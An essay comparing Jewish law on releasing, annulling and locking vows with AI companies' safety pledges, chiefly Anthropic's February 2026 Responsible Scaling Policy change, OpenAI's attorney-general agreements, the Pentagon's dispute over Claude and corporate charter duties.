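Rabbi Eliezer drew his proof from Moses, who had sworn to his father-in-law to stay in Midian because he feared two enemies in Egypt. God told Moses he could return because the men who had sought his life were dead, and Rabbi Eliezer counted their deaths as a new development. The Sages replied that the two men had not died but had become poor. Abraham ben David took this to mean that poverty is common enough for Moses to have considered it. On another reading, which Caro attributes to Rashi, the leading medieval commentator on the Talmud, the men were already poor when Moses swore, so nothing new had happened.

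In a stranger case, Rabbi Ishmael, son of Rabbi Yose, wanted release from a vow. The Sages suggested one opening after another, but he had thought of all of them when he vowed. A launderer, angry that he was giving the Sages so much trouble, hit him with a rack. Ishmael said he had not vowed with a beating in mind, and this became his opening. A later rabbi objected that the blow was a new development. Rav Ashi answered that it was not, because plenty of insolent people trouble scholars.

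The best-known case involves Rabbi Akiva, who was uneducated when he became engaged to the daughter of the wealthy Ben Kalba Savua. Her father vowed that she would have no benefit from his property. Akiva went away to study and came back a great scholar. His father-in-law did not recognise him and asked him for release from the vow. Akiva asked whether he would have made it if his daughter's husband had been a great scholar. The father-in-law said he would not have, if he had known the husband would learn even one chapter or one law. Akiva then revealed who he was, and his father-in-law gave him half his money.

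This is hard to reconcile with the case of the scribe, since Akiva also became a scholar only after the vow. The medieval French commentators called Tosafot argued that people who go off to study commonly become great scholars. David ha-Levi Segal, a 17th-century authority, questioned this argument because the father-in-law apparently did not know that Akiva had gone to study.

Maimonides distinguishes between regretting an oath and wishing that events had gone differently. Suppose a man swears to take nothing from his neighbour, who then becomes the scribe. If the man still wants nothing from him and only wishes that someone else had been appointed, a sage may not release him, even if he says "had I known, I would not have sworn". If the appointment makes him truly sorry that he swore, the sage may release him. Caro, in his commentary on Maimonides, says that this distinction explains the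 case of Akiva's father-in-law, who was happy to have a scholar in the family and regretted only the vow. Isserles accepts the practical result, which is that a sage may not suggest a new development to someone who has no regrets, but may act on regret that the person brings to him.

In the *Shulchan Aruch*, Caro lets the sage raise a later event as grounds for release only if it is very common, which excludes both the scribe and the synagogue. Isserles adds that poverty and pregnancy are common enough, but death is not. Death happens every day, so Caro had to explain why it does not count. One of his answers is that the death of a person's enemies is not common. Others ruled that even a sick man's death does not count unless he was already dying, because most sick people recover.

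Mistaken vows never bind, so if overlooking a common event makes a vow a kind of mistake, it is unclear why anyone needs a sage to release it. Solomon ibn Adret answered that such a vow is only partly a mistake. The man who overlooked a common event was not wrong about the facts when he spoke, unlike the husband who thought his wife had stolen his purse.

### The opposite rule in contract law

English and American contract law works roughly the other way round. Courts may excuse people from a contract when an event that nobody foresaw makes it impossible or pointless to perform. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), an English court excused the owners of a music hall from a contract to hire it out for concerts, because the hall had burned down before the first one. If the parties could have foreseen the event, courts tend to hold them to the contract, because they could have written a term about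 it or charged more for the risk.

A contract divides risks between two parties, so someone who saw a risk and said nothing has usually accepted it. Release from a vow depends instead on what would have deterred one person from making it, and a remote possibility deters nobody. Since other people rely on a safety pledge, the contract rule seems fairer for companies. A developer that could foresee tough competition should have provided for it in the pledge.

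### What Anthropic had promised

In the first version of the RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic committed in bold type to pause scaling (making its AI systems more capable) or delay releases whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It expected its main near-term commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints". In a footnote, it rejected the excuse that other companies' models were dangerous too, because accepting that excuse could start a race to the bottom.

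The pause commitment had one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency". GovAI cites Anthropic's example of a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops it, where AI could help in the defence. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic described itself as "unilaterally adopting" the RSP and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

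Version 2, from October 2024, kept the pledge but widened the exception. In version 2.2, the last before the change, Anthropic still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. As a last resort, it would withdraw a released model or delete a trained one.

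A footnote contained the wider exception, which applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

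### The change of February 24, 2026

Version 3.0, which the board approved, dropped the general promise to pause. It separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, as GovAI points out, but moved security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from the commitments to the recommendations. It kept a duty to delay only in the scenarios described in Appendix A.

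Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, it could not show whether the risk was low or high, and more powerful models came out before longer studies were finished.

The second reason was that governments had acted slowly on AI safety and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

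In the policy itself, Anthropic worried that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It described this as a collective action problem. Each developer's restraint does little good unless others also hold back, and a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

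The old policy was becoming harder to apply by then. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement, although its Risk Reports may cover some of the same material.

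### Was it a promise?

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that a policy for a wholly new kind of risk was always likely to change a great deal. A voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He hoped such policies would push companies to build safeguards and give regulators something to copy. METR's first description of these policies included an escape clause. He also expects that, in the current political climate, a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. Anthropic might still pause one day, but he thinks it can't yet specify in advance when that would be wise.

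In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the previous policy had committed it to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This is hard to reconcile with the argument from escape clauses. The footnote on rivals shows that Anthropic's description was not quite true, but if Anthropic itself remembered the pledge as unconditional, it was reasonable for outsiders to do so too.

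Mowshowitz collected evidence that people had treated the pledge as binding in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi. When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the bold sentence. After the change, Hubinger said that this had been a statement about where the lines were, not a promise that they would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP tied them to the mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

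Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever trusted the policy.

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old RSP unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted the company held to account for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz largely agreed, and gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it wanted to release a model in violation of the old rules.

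GovAI's researchers were also negative at first but became more positive about the new version on closer reading. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which it believed would leave it behind and unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception for rivals, but this would have given it a motive to play down how much danger its own models added. The third option, which they think was the best, was to drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks.

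They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that is too dangerous, that some people have lost trust in its word, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They suggest less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

GovAI's comparison leaves out a fourth option, which was to write the new policy but hold it back until a model reached a threshold whose requirements Anthropic could not meet. Karnofsky opposed this on balance, though he did not think it would have been obviously wrong. He thought the old requirements were already distorting Anthropic's planning, and he wished the change had come sooner.

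### The case before a sage

Vow law distinguishes between having good reasons to stop keeping a vow and being properly released from it, two matters that Habryka and Mowshowitz discuss together. A person who stops for good reasons has still broken the vow unless they obtain a proper release. So it matters whether Anthropic's reasons would have counted as grounds for release.

The sage would first ask whether Anthropic regretted ever making the pledge. Anthropic's announcement suggests it did not. The company credits the RSP with pushing it to build better filters against weapons-related misuse, and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. It had hoped the RSP would make safeguards a requirement for training and launching models, so possible delays were part of the method it praises. In this respect, Anthropic is like the woman who is glad of her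 six sober months. Karnofsky comes closer to what the law requires, because he thinks promising to pause unilaterally was never a good idea.

Maimonides' distinction raises a further difficulty, because Anthropic's disappointment with events would justify release only if it had made the company sorry about the pledge itself. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a comment quoted on thezvi that "we misjudged what the environment would look like", but his disappointment was with the prospects for policy and coordination. Anthropic wishes that governments and rivals had behaved better, much as the man in the Mishnah wishes that someone else had become the scribe.

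If regret was lacking, the sage could look for something Anthropic had overlooked in 2023, but there is not much. In the first version of its pledge, Anthropic considered that other companies might build dangerous models and refused to treat that as an excuse. In the second, it described a careless rival and decided how it would respond. Anthropic also says it recognised from the beginning that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. Like Rabbi Ishmael, it had already thought of most of the openings anyone could suggest.

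The ambiguity of the thresholds is the best candidate for a ground for release, because it surprised Anthropic, which might have written a different pledge had it foreseen the problem. But when the company could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. That experience is a good reason to rewrite the triggers but a weaker reason to give up the promise to pause.

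A careless rival taking advantage of a company that pauses alone cannot count as a new development, because by Anthropic's account that situation had not arisen. The political climate did change, but a sage following Caro could cite this as grounds for release only if such changes are very common. They probably are, because governments are often slow to regulate a new industry. Under contract law, however, their frequency would count against Anthropic, because it could have foreseen the risk and written it into the policy.

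Rabbi Tzadok's objection applies to the collective action argument. Suppose a sage asked Anthropic, "Would you have promised to pause if you had known that pausing might make the world less safe?" No company that claims to care about safety could answer yes. By asking the same question, the sage could release any developer from any promise to hold back alone, and then there would be no such pledges. Anthropic could reply that the Sages allowed the question about parents when the vow concerned the parents, and that its pledge was about safety from the start. This is fair, but Anthropic would need evidence that this particular pledge had become dangerous, and in February 2026 it had only a forecast.

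So a sage would probably have refused to release Anthropic from its pledge, even without Maimonides' rule against releasing a vow that has not yet taken effect. That doesn't make Anthropic's decision wrong, because vow law can require people to keep a promise they should not have made. GovAI may be right that an honest retreat was better than leaving in place a pledge that Anthropic would not have followed.

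### Whose regret?

A sage who releases a vow relies on one person's account of his own mind, but a company has no single mind to describe. Karnofsky regrets a promise that others made before he joined Anthropic, Bowman regrets the circumstances, and Hubinger denies having promised that the lines would not change. The board could adopt any of these views as the company's own, and no outsider could say it was insincere.

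Anthropic's financial interest makes the problem worse. Akiva's father-in-law gave away half his fortune once he was released from his vow, which is good evidence that his regret was real. Anthropic stood to gain from its release, since it no longer risked having to hold back a valuable model. A man who wants to be released from a vow against drinking wine also stands to gain, but he bears most of the harm if he is fooling himself, whereas much of the harm from Anthropic's self-deception would fall on other people.

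A company's actions after its release may reveal more than its statements of regret. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where the RSP did not require it. In November it delayed its next training run, and Amodei explained that it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The old pledge rested on much the same reasoning. The delay suggests that Anthropic still wanted to hold back when its safeguards fell short, like the man who still wants nothing from the scribe. It also shows that the company can pause alone for six weeks, although Karnofsky objected to pauses that might last for years.

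A written list of risks and grounds for release can make release depend less on anyone's state of mind. When a company makes a pledge, it could list the risks it has accepted, such as slow regulation or a rival that refuses to follow, and the discoveries that would justify release. Anthropic did part of this in its footnote on rivals. With a full list, a company could not later present an accepted risk as a surprise, and outsiders could check its reasons for release against the text.

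## Annulment by a father or husband, and override by owners or governments

A vow can also end without the person who made it regretting it or asking for release. Numbers 30 lets a father cancel the vow of a young daughter in his household, and a husband cancel his wife's. The man must act on the day he learns of the vow. If he says nothing that day, his silence confirms it and he can no longer cancel it. The vow of a widow or a divorced woman stands, because she is under no man's authority.

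Sefaria's *Matot*, a collection of texts on the chapter, translates the verse as saying that a man who lets the day pass and cancels the vow anyway "shall bear her guilt". The vow is still in force, but he is to blame instead of her if she breaks it.

An annulment takes effect even if the woman does not know about it. A rabbinic commentary in the same collection describes a woman who vows to be a nazirite, does not hear that her vow has been annulled, and drinks wine. She has broken no vow, but she still needs God's forgiveness, since she thought she was breaking one.

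### Until nightfall

Under the Mishnah, a father or husband can cancel a vow until nightfall on the day he hears of it. If he hears of it on Friday evening, he has that night and all of the Sabbath, but if he hears just before nightfall, he may have only minutes. Two rabbis instead allowed a full 24 hours. The nightfall rule has some support in a verse that refers to "the day he finds out", and the 24-hour rule in one that refers to silence "from that day to the next". Maimonides keeps to nightfall, according to OU Torah's *2,833. Annulling Vows All Day Long*. My Jewish Learning's *Nedarim 76* presents the subject as "Tips for dodging vow annulment", and one obvious way to do so under the nightfall rule is to let the husband hear of the vow at dusk, when he has little time left to cancel it.

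A husband may cancel only those of his wife's vows by which she afflicts herself or that affect relations between them. The Mishnah's examples of affliction concern washing and wearing adornments, but Rabbi Yose denied that giving these up is affliction, as OU Torah's *Nedarim 10:8-11:1* records.

A husband also cannot decide in advance whether his wife's vows will stand. If he leaves on a journey and confirms every vow she will make before he returns, his words have no effect. Rabbi Eliezer thought that he could at least cancel them in advance, since a man who can cancel a binding vow can surely cancel one that does not bind yet. The majority disagreed, reasoning that the Bible mentions upholding and annulling together, so a husband cannot annul a vow until he can uphold it.

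Once a couple are fully married, the husband cannot cancel vows his wife made earlier. Scholars therefore had a custom, described in Sefaria's *Mishnah Nedarim.10.3*, of cancelling such vows before the wedding. The father would tell his daughter that all the vows she had made in his house were void, and the bridegroom would say the same about her vows up to the wedding.

Annulment also differs from release by a sage in that it ends a vow only from that moment, while release removes the vow from the start. In an example from the Talmud's tractate on nazirites, a woman vows to be a nazirite and a friend who hears her says "and I". If the woman's husband annuls her vow, she is free but her friend is still a nazirite. If a sage had released her instead, the friend would be free too, because there would never have been a vow for her to join.

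### A rule about authority over women

These rules rest on men's authority over the women of their households. A wife cannot annul her husband's vow, and a mother cannot annul her daughter's. The chapter does not require the man to have a good reason.

Rabbi Rachel Barenblat, whom Sefaria quotes, calls the text challenging for many women today. She rejects its assumption that men are powerful and women vulnerable, but keeps the idea that people who care for the vulnerable should help them make safe promises. Her examples are a parent whose child is drawn to a cult and a mentor whose student's self-worth depends on keeping an impossible promise. She takes the verse on widows and divorced women to mean that people can learn to make wise decisions for themselves.

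The law only partly fits this reading. A power to cancel vows of self-affliction could protect a woman from harming herself, but the power to cancel vows that affect the marriage protects the husband. The collection also includes a passage by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, who count the freedom to make promises among the most basic freedoms. In their view, a person whose promises someone else can cancel lacks a basic freedom.

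The annulment procedure can be separated from the authority of a father or husband, which is not a model for how owners or governments should treat a company. Under the procedure, someone other than the speaker hears of a commitment and has a short time to object, after which they must accept it. Several parties can override an AI company's pledge or make it very hard to keep, and most of them face no such deadline.

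### Anthropic's founders

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its charter gave a single special share to a holding company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions but no claim on profits. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

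The board approves changes to the RSP without a shareholder vote, so the share does not let the founders cancel a safety pledge directly. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the general shareholder vote fills three of the seven board seats and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four. With a full board, the founders' three directors would need a fourth vote to drop a pledge.

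The founders' control may protect pledges more than it threatens them. If investors tired of a promise that delayed a profitable model, they could not outvote the founders. Anthropic warns buyers of ordinary shares in its filing that they generally won't affect the outcome of any vote. A founder could also give away 98% of their shares and keep the same voting power, so the founders might lose relatively little money by keeping an expensive promise. But if the founders turned against the promise, other shareholders could do nothing about it. The founders are poor candidates for the outsider's role anyway, since one of them is the chief executive.

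Suppliers have influence through contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Amazon and Google also held 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, but in shares with no vote on general matters.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

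OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", so few officials have a better claim to speak for the people safety pledges are meant to protect.

In October 2024 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of OpenAI's business. After she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 Jennings agreed not to object to the revised plan, in return for several commitments. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit's board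 can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Jennings also gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

California's terms are more exact. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the business;
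- a change to the mission in its charter;
- a charter amendment that takes away the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces its other rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice must contain all the material facts, and an incomplete one does not count as filed. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day. OpenAI therefore can't shorten the review by filing late in the day or leaving out unfavorable facts. The attorney general may hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

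The attorney general has a right to notice but no express veto. If he dislikes a change, he has to persuade OpenAI or go to court. His silence doesn't confirm the change, because he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none." The husband's silence gives the woman certainty about her vow, but OpenAI is no safer on day 22 than on day 20. That seems right for an official who protects the public and may learn of a problem late, although it removes much of the one-day rule's appeal to the party making the commitment.

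The list also leaves out OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety policies. The company had to give California 21 days' notice of any material change to the safety committee's powers, but this rule did not cover its August 2026 decision to rewrite the framework. Adding the framework to the list would be a small amendment with a large effect. OpenAI cannot drop the existing terms alone, because ending the agreement requires written consent from both sides. Both attorneys general have said they will keep watching, and the *november update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign on OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Jennings as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

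### The Pentagon and the limits on Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department concerned two contractual limits on the use of its model Claude: bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24, the day Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and gave the company until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

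On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. The department told Anthropic by email the next day, and on March 6 ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this timeline from the later court opinion.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation under a broader 2018 law, so the Pentagon can continue removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can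 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20 Morse predicted that the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Anthropic kept its limits and lost the government as a customer. This differs from a husband's annulment, which would release a woman from her vow and let her drink wine. But under the judgment, other companies that set such limits also risk losing the government's business. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that they made no difference. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being called a security threat.

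The department was already using Claude when Hegseth demanded the new terms. If silence had confirmed the old terms, he would have been too late. But the court's opinion, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, suggests an answer to that argument. Claude's behaviour can change whenever Anthropic trains a new model, and the judges did not expect the military to keep using old models "trapped in amber." The words of a vow stay the same after a husband confirms it, but a customer who accepts a company's limits on one model has not necessarily accepted how the next model will apply them.

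The case also shows that a hearing after the event may be worth little. Anthropic argued that the department had claimed urgency to skip the advance notice required by law. The court held that any error was harmless because the department sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic replied, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider. By then the order to remove Claude was almost three months old, and the official who heard the objection had made the original decision. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the missing notice is one of the grounds for Anthropic's petition.

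### Would an objection window strengthen pledges?

A company could copy the biblical procedure fairly directly. It would publish a pledge and give its controlling shareholders, say, 30 days to object in public. The shareholders would agree in writing beforehand that silence means acceptance and that they will not use their votes against the pledge later. They would then have to voice any doubts before anyone knew which profitable model the pledge might hold back.

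Owners might respond by objecting to every pledge, to keep their options open. The scholars' custom before weddings illustrates this risk, because a man about to lose the power to annul vows has a reason to annul them all. Someone buying an AI company could likewise demand that it cancel its pledges before the sale. The majority's rule against annulling vows in advance would help with future pledges, since owners would have to object to a particular text. To protect existing pledges, the company would need a term that keeps them in force through a sale.

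Rabbi Ishmael and Rabbi Akiva disagreed about vows that take effect later. If a widow makes a vow that will take effect in a month and remarries before then, Ishmael held that her new husband can annul it because she is married when it takes effect, but Akiva held that he can't because she was unmarried when she made it. Akiva's rule is much better for if-then commitments, which may not be triggered until the company has new owners.

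Governments are harder to include, because a department's silence under one secretary would not bind the next, and no company can prevent a legislature from changing the law. The defence department would be a particularly bad choice to hold a right to object, because it is a customer that wanted the limits removed.

A window for objecting to changes would probably do more good than one for objecting to new pledges. Anthropic's own board dropped the promise to pause, while the limits on military use survived an attack from outside, so the more pressing danger is that a company abandons its own pledge. California's 21-day period is a good starting point, but the change should not take effect until the period ends, and an objection should suspend it until someone independent has decided. For OpenAI, the attorneys general could hold the right to object. Anthropic is a for-profit company without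 a nonprofit parent, so the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be the natural holder.

The rule about late annulment is worth borrowing too. If an owner or a government forces a company to drop a pledge after the time for objecting has passed, the company should say publicly who demanded it, and that party should be responsible for the consequences.

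## Vows that are permanent or hard to release

A person who vows for life can still ask a sage for release. Jewish law recognises few vows that rule this out, and the clearest example is the vow of a special type of nazirite.

### Two nazirites for life

Someone who says "I am a nazirite forever" remains one until he dies. If his hair grows too heavy, he may cut it once every twelve months, and he brings three animals as offerings each time. The precedent is Absalom, King David's son, who cut his hair "from year to year". The Hebrew phrase literally refers to "days". Bertinoro shows that this can mean a year by comparing it with the law on selling a house in a walled city, in his notes to *Mishnayos Nazir Perek 1 Mishnah 2*.

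Small differences in wording matter here too. *Duration of Nazirism* translates a chapter of Maimonides' code in which a man who vows to be a nazirite "for 1,000 years" has set a fixed term, even though he won't live to the end of it. A nazirite with a fixed term may not cut his hair until the term ends, so this man is bound more strictly than one who said "forever".

In the Book of Judges, an angel announces before Samson's birth that he will be a nazirite, so Samson never makes the vow himself. He could not drink wine or cut his hair, but he was allowed contact with the dead. Someone who says "I am a nazirite like Samson" takes on the same terms for life and may not take the yearly haircut allowed to other lifelong nazirites.

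The Mishnah distinguishes the ordinary lifelong nazirite from the Samson nazirite by their rules on hair and impurity. Maimonides adds that a Samson nazirite cannot obtain release, because Samson's status lasted forever. This reason is puzzling, since the ordinary lifelong nazirite has also vowed forever and Maimonides does not bar his release. Perhaps the difference is that Samson's status came from heaven, so he had no vow of his own to regret.

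| What the man says | When he may cut his hair | Can a sage release him? |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a nazirite forever" | Every twelve months, if it is heavy | Yes |
| "I am a nazirite for 1,000 years" | Not in his lifetime | Yes |
| "I am a nazirite like the hairs of my head" | Every thirty days, because he has taken on one ordinary term for each hair | Yes |
| "I am a nazirite like Samson" | Never | No |

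### Oaths on the understanding of many

Courts sometimes needed a vow that the speaker could not easily escape. All Daf's *A Neder B'Rabim* describes the case of a priest who has married a woman forbidden to priests. He may not serve in the Temple until he vows to take no benefit from her. He may then serve at once and divorce her afterwards, so the court is relying on a vow that he could ask a sage to release him from the same day.

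Some rabbis held that nobody could release a vow made in public, but others disagreed. Ameimar ruled that even if a public vow can be released, one made "on the understanding of many" cannot be released for an optional purpose. The speaker ties such a vow to what other people have in mind, so he cannot be released just because he changes his own mind. He would need their consent, according to the explanation in Sefaria's translation.

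Religious duties are an exception. Maimonides describes a man who swears, on the understanding of many, to take no benefit from certain people. Their town then needs someone to teach Torah, circumcise boys or slaughter animals, and he is the only one available. A sage may release him so that he can do the work and accept payment for it.

In the Talmud's example, Rav Aha made a schoolteacher vow on the understanding of many to stop teaching, because he was negligent with the children. According to Sefaria's translation, he hit them too much. Ravina later had the vow released and reinstated him, because nobody could find another teacher who was as careful.

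AI companies make a similar argument when they say that if they hold back, less careful developers will take their place. The story shows how easily that argument can defeat a rule meant to protect people, since the children got back the teacher who had hit them. But at least Ravina, not the teacher, decided that no one better was available. If a pledge has this kind of exception, someone outside the company should likewise decide whether the other developers are less careful.

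### Locking an oath with another oath

Maimonides also considers a man who swears an oath and then swears never to have it released. The second oath only adds a step to the release. If he comes to regret it, he first asks for release from the second oath and then from the original one.

Attaching a penalty to the release of a vow doesn't make the vow more binding if a sage can lift the penalty too. For example, one man swore to give up wine forever if he ever had his first oath released, and a sage can release him from that second oath as well.

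No sage can release a Samson nazirite, which may be why Jews in the Ottoman Empire used becoming one as a penalty for breaking a promise. *The Samson Nazirite Vow in the Sixteenth Century* (Morell, 1989) describes the practice as widespread. People said they would become Samson nazirites if they did, or failed to do, a certain thing. In one case, a man made the vow conditional on divorcing his wife unless she agreed to his taking a second. The earliest trace is a single 15th-century document in Judeo-Spanish, but one 16th-century rabbi, Moses Trani, left 46 rulings on the subject. Some communities tried to ban the practice.

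The most famous case dates from about 1513. Isaac Shulal, the political leader of Egypt's Jews, swore he would sooner become a Samson nazirite than appoint a certain rabbi as a judge. After a thorough search, he found nobody else qualified. Jewish Vues' *The Egyptian Samsonite* explains how the rabbis he consulted looked for a way out of the vow.

Since the rabbis could not release Shulal from the penalty, they examined the wording of his vow. The Talmud requires a person who says "I am like Samson" to identify which Samson he means, for example by adding "the husband of Delilah", because other men have the same name. Jacob Berav argued that the vow was void because Shulal had added nothing. Elijah Mizrahi replied that it stood because Shulal had said "nazirite" and had meant the biblical Samson. According to Caro, even Berav declined to act on his lenient argument.

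A company that cannot amend a pledge will have an incentive to reinterpret it instead. This may be worse than an open amendment, because outsiders may not notice that the meaning has changed when the text has not. A pledge that is hard to change therefore needs unusually precise wording and an independent interpreter.

Other people tried to name a releaser who would never be available. In a ruling Morell cites, a man said that only Moses could release him from his oath, at the resurrection of the dead.

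Religious authorities have also tried to restrict release for everyone. From the middle of the 8th century, the heads of the Babylonian academies stopped releasing oaths except in cases of pressing need. Morell notes that release seems to have resumed everywhere after their era. A restriction like this, which depends on those in charge, lasts only as long as their successors agree with it.

### Pledges that companies call lasting

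Anthropic could add a sentence to its RSP forbidding the board to weaken the policy. But the board approves changes to the RSP, so it could delete that sentence first and then weaken the policy. Like the second oath, such a sentence adds protection only if it is hard to undo.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep its models' weights for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers every model it had publicly released and, from then on, models it used significantly inside the company. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and without them nobody can run the model again.

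Anthropic's promise to keep model weights is closer to the ordinary lifelong nazirite's vow than to Samson's. It lasts for the company's lifetime, but Anthropic did not name anyone else whose consent it would need to withdraw the promise. Anthropic may also stop offering an old model to customers as long as it keeps the weights, which resembles the lifelong nazirite's yearly haircut and makes the promise much cheaper to keep for decades.

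Circumstances could still change. When Anthropic made the promise, its RSP provided for deleting a trained model as a last resort, so the two documents could have conflicted if the company couldn't protect a model from theft. The promise also doesn't protect old models after the company closes, when they may be most at risk. Giving copies to an outside archive would help, but thieves could then target the archive too.

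A duty in a company's charter is harder to remove. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must balance against shareholders' financial interests. Its stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

Until 2020, Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, let a company remove such a duty only if holders of two-thirds of its shares approved. The legislature then dropped this requirement, so an ordinary majority is now enough unless the company's charter demands more. The change made the duty easier to remove at companies that had relied on the statute to protect it, even though their charters had stayed the same.

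The board must also propose the amendment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors and the founders control the shareholder vote, so neither group could remove the public benefit alone under the ordinary rule. This is a real constraint because the two groups have different interests.

However, Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. Having a failsafe is sensible, but anyone judging how secure the charter is has to count it as a possible route to changing it.

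The charter's wording is also so broad that directors could approve or cancel a pause and say in either case that they were serving humanity in the long term. Only shareholders with a large enough stake may sue to enforce the balancing duty, so most of the people it is meant to benefit cannot. A company could combine the strengths of both documents by putting a few specific promises in its charter, such as a minimum notice period before it weakens its safety policy.

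### Commitment against flexibility

Economists describe a trade-off between commitment, which guards against temptation, and flexibility, which lets people respond to what they learn. Whether a pledge should allow release depends partly on how good the releaser is.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that there is a 0.3 probability that circumstances have truly changed and a company ought to drop its pledge. Keeping the pledge in that case causes a loss of 4, while dropping it when circumstances have not changed causes a loss of 10. The right decision causes no loss in either case.

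If nobody can ever release the company, the expected cost is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Now suppose that someone can, and that this releaser makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, whether or not circumstances have changed. The expected cost is:

*e* × (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10) = 8.2*e*

Allowing release is better only if 8.2*e* is less than 1.2, so *e* must be below about 0.15. A releaser who is right 80% of the time (*e* = 0.2) would produce a loss of 1.64, which is worse than the 1.2 from having no releaser.

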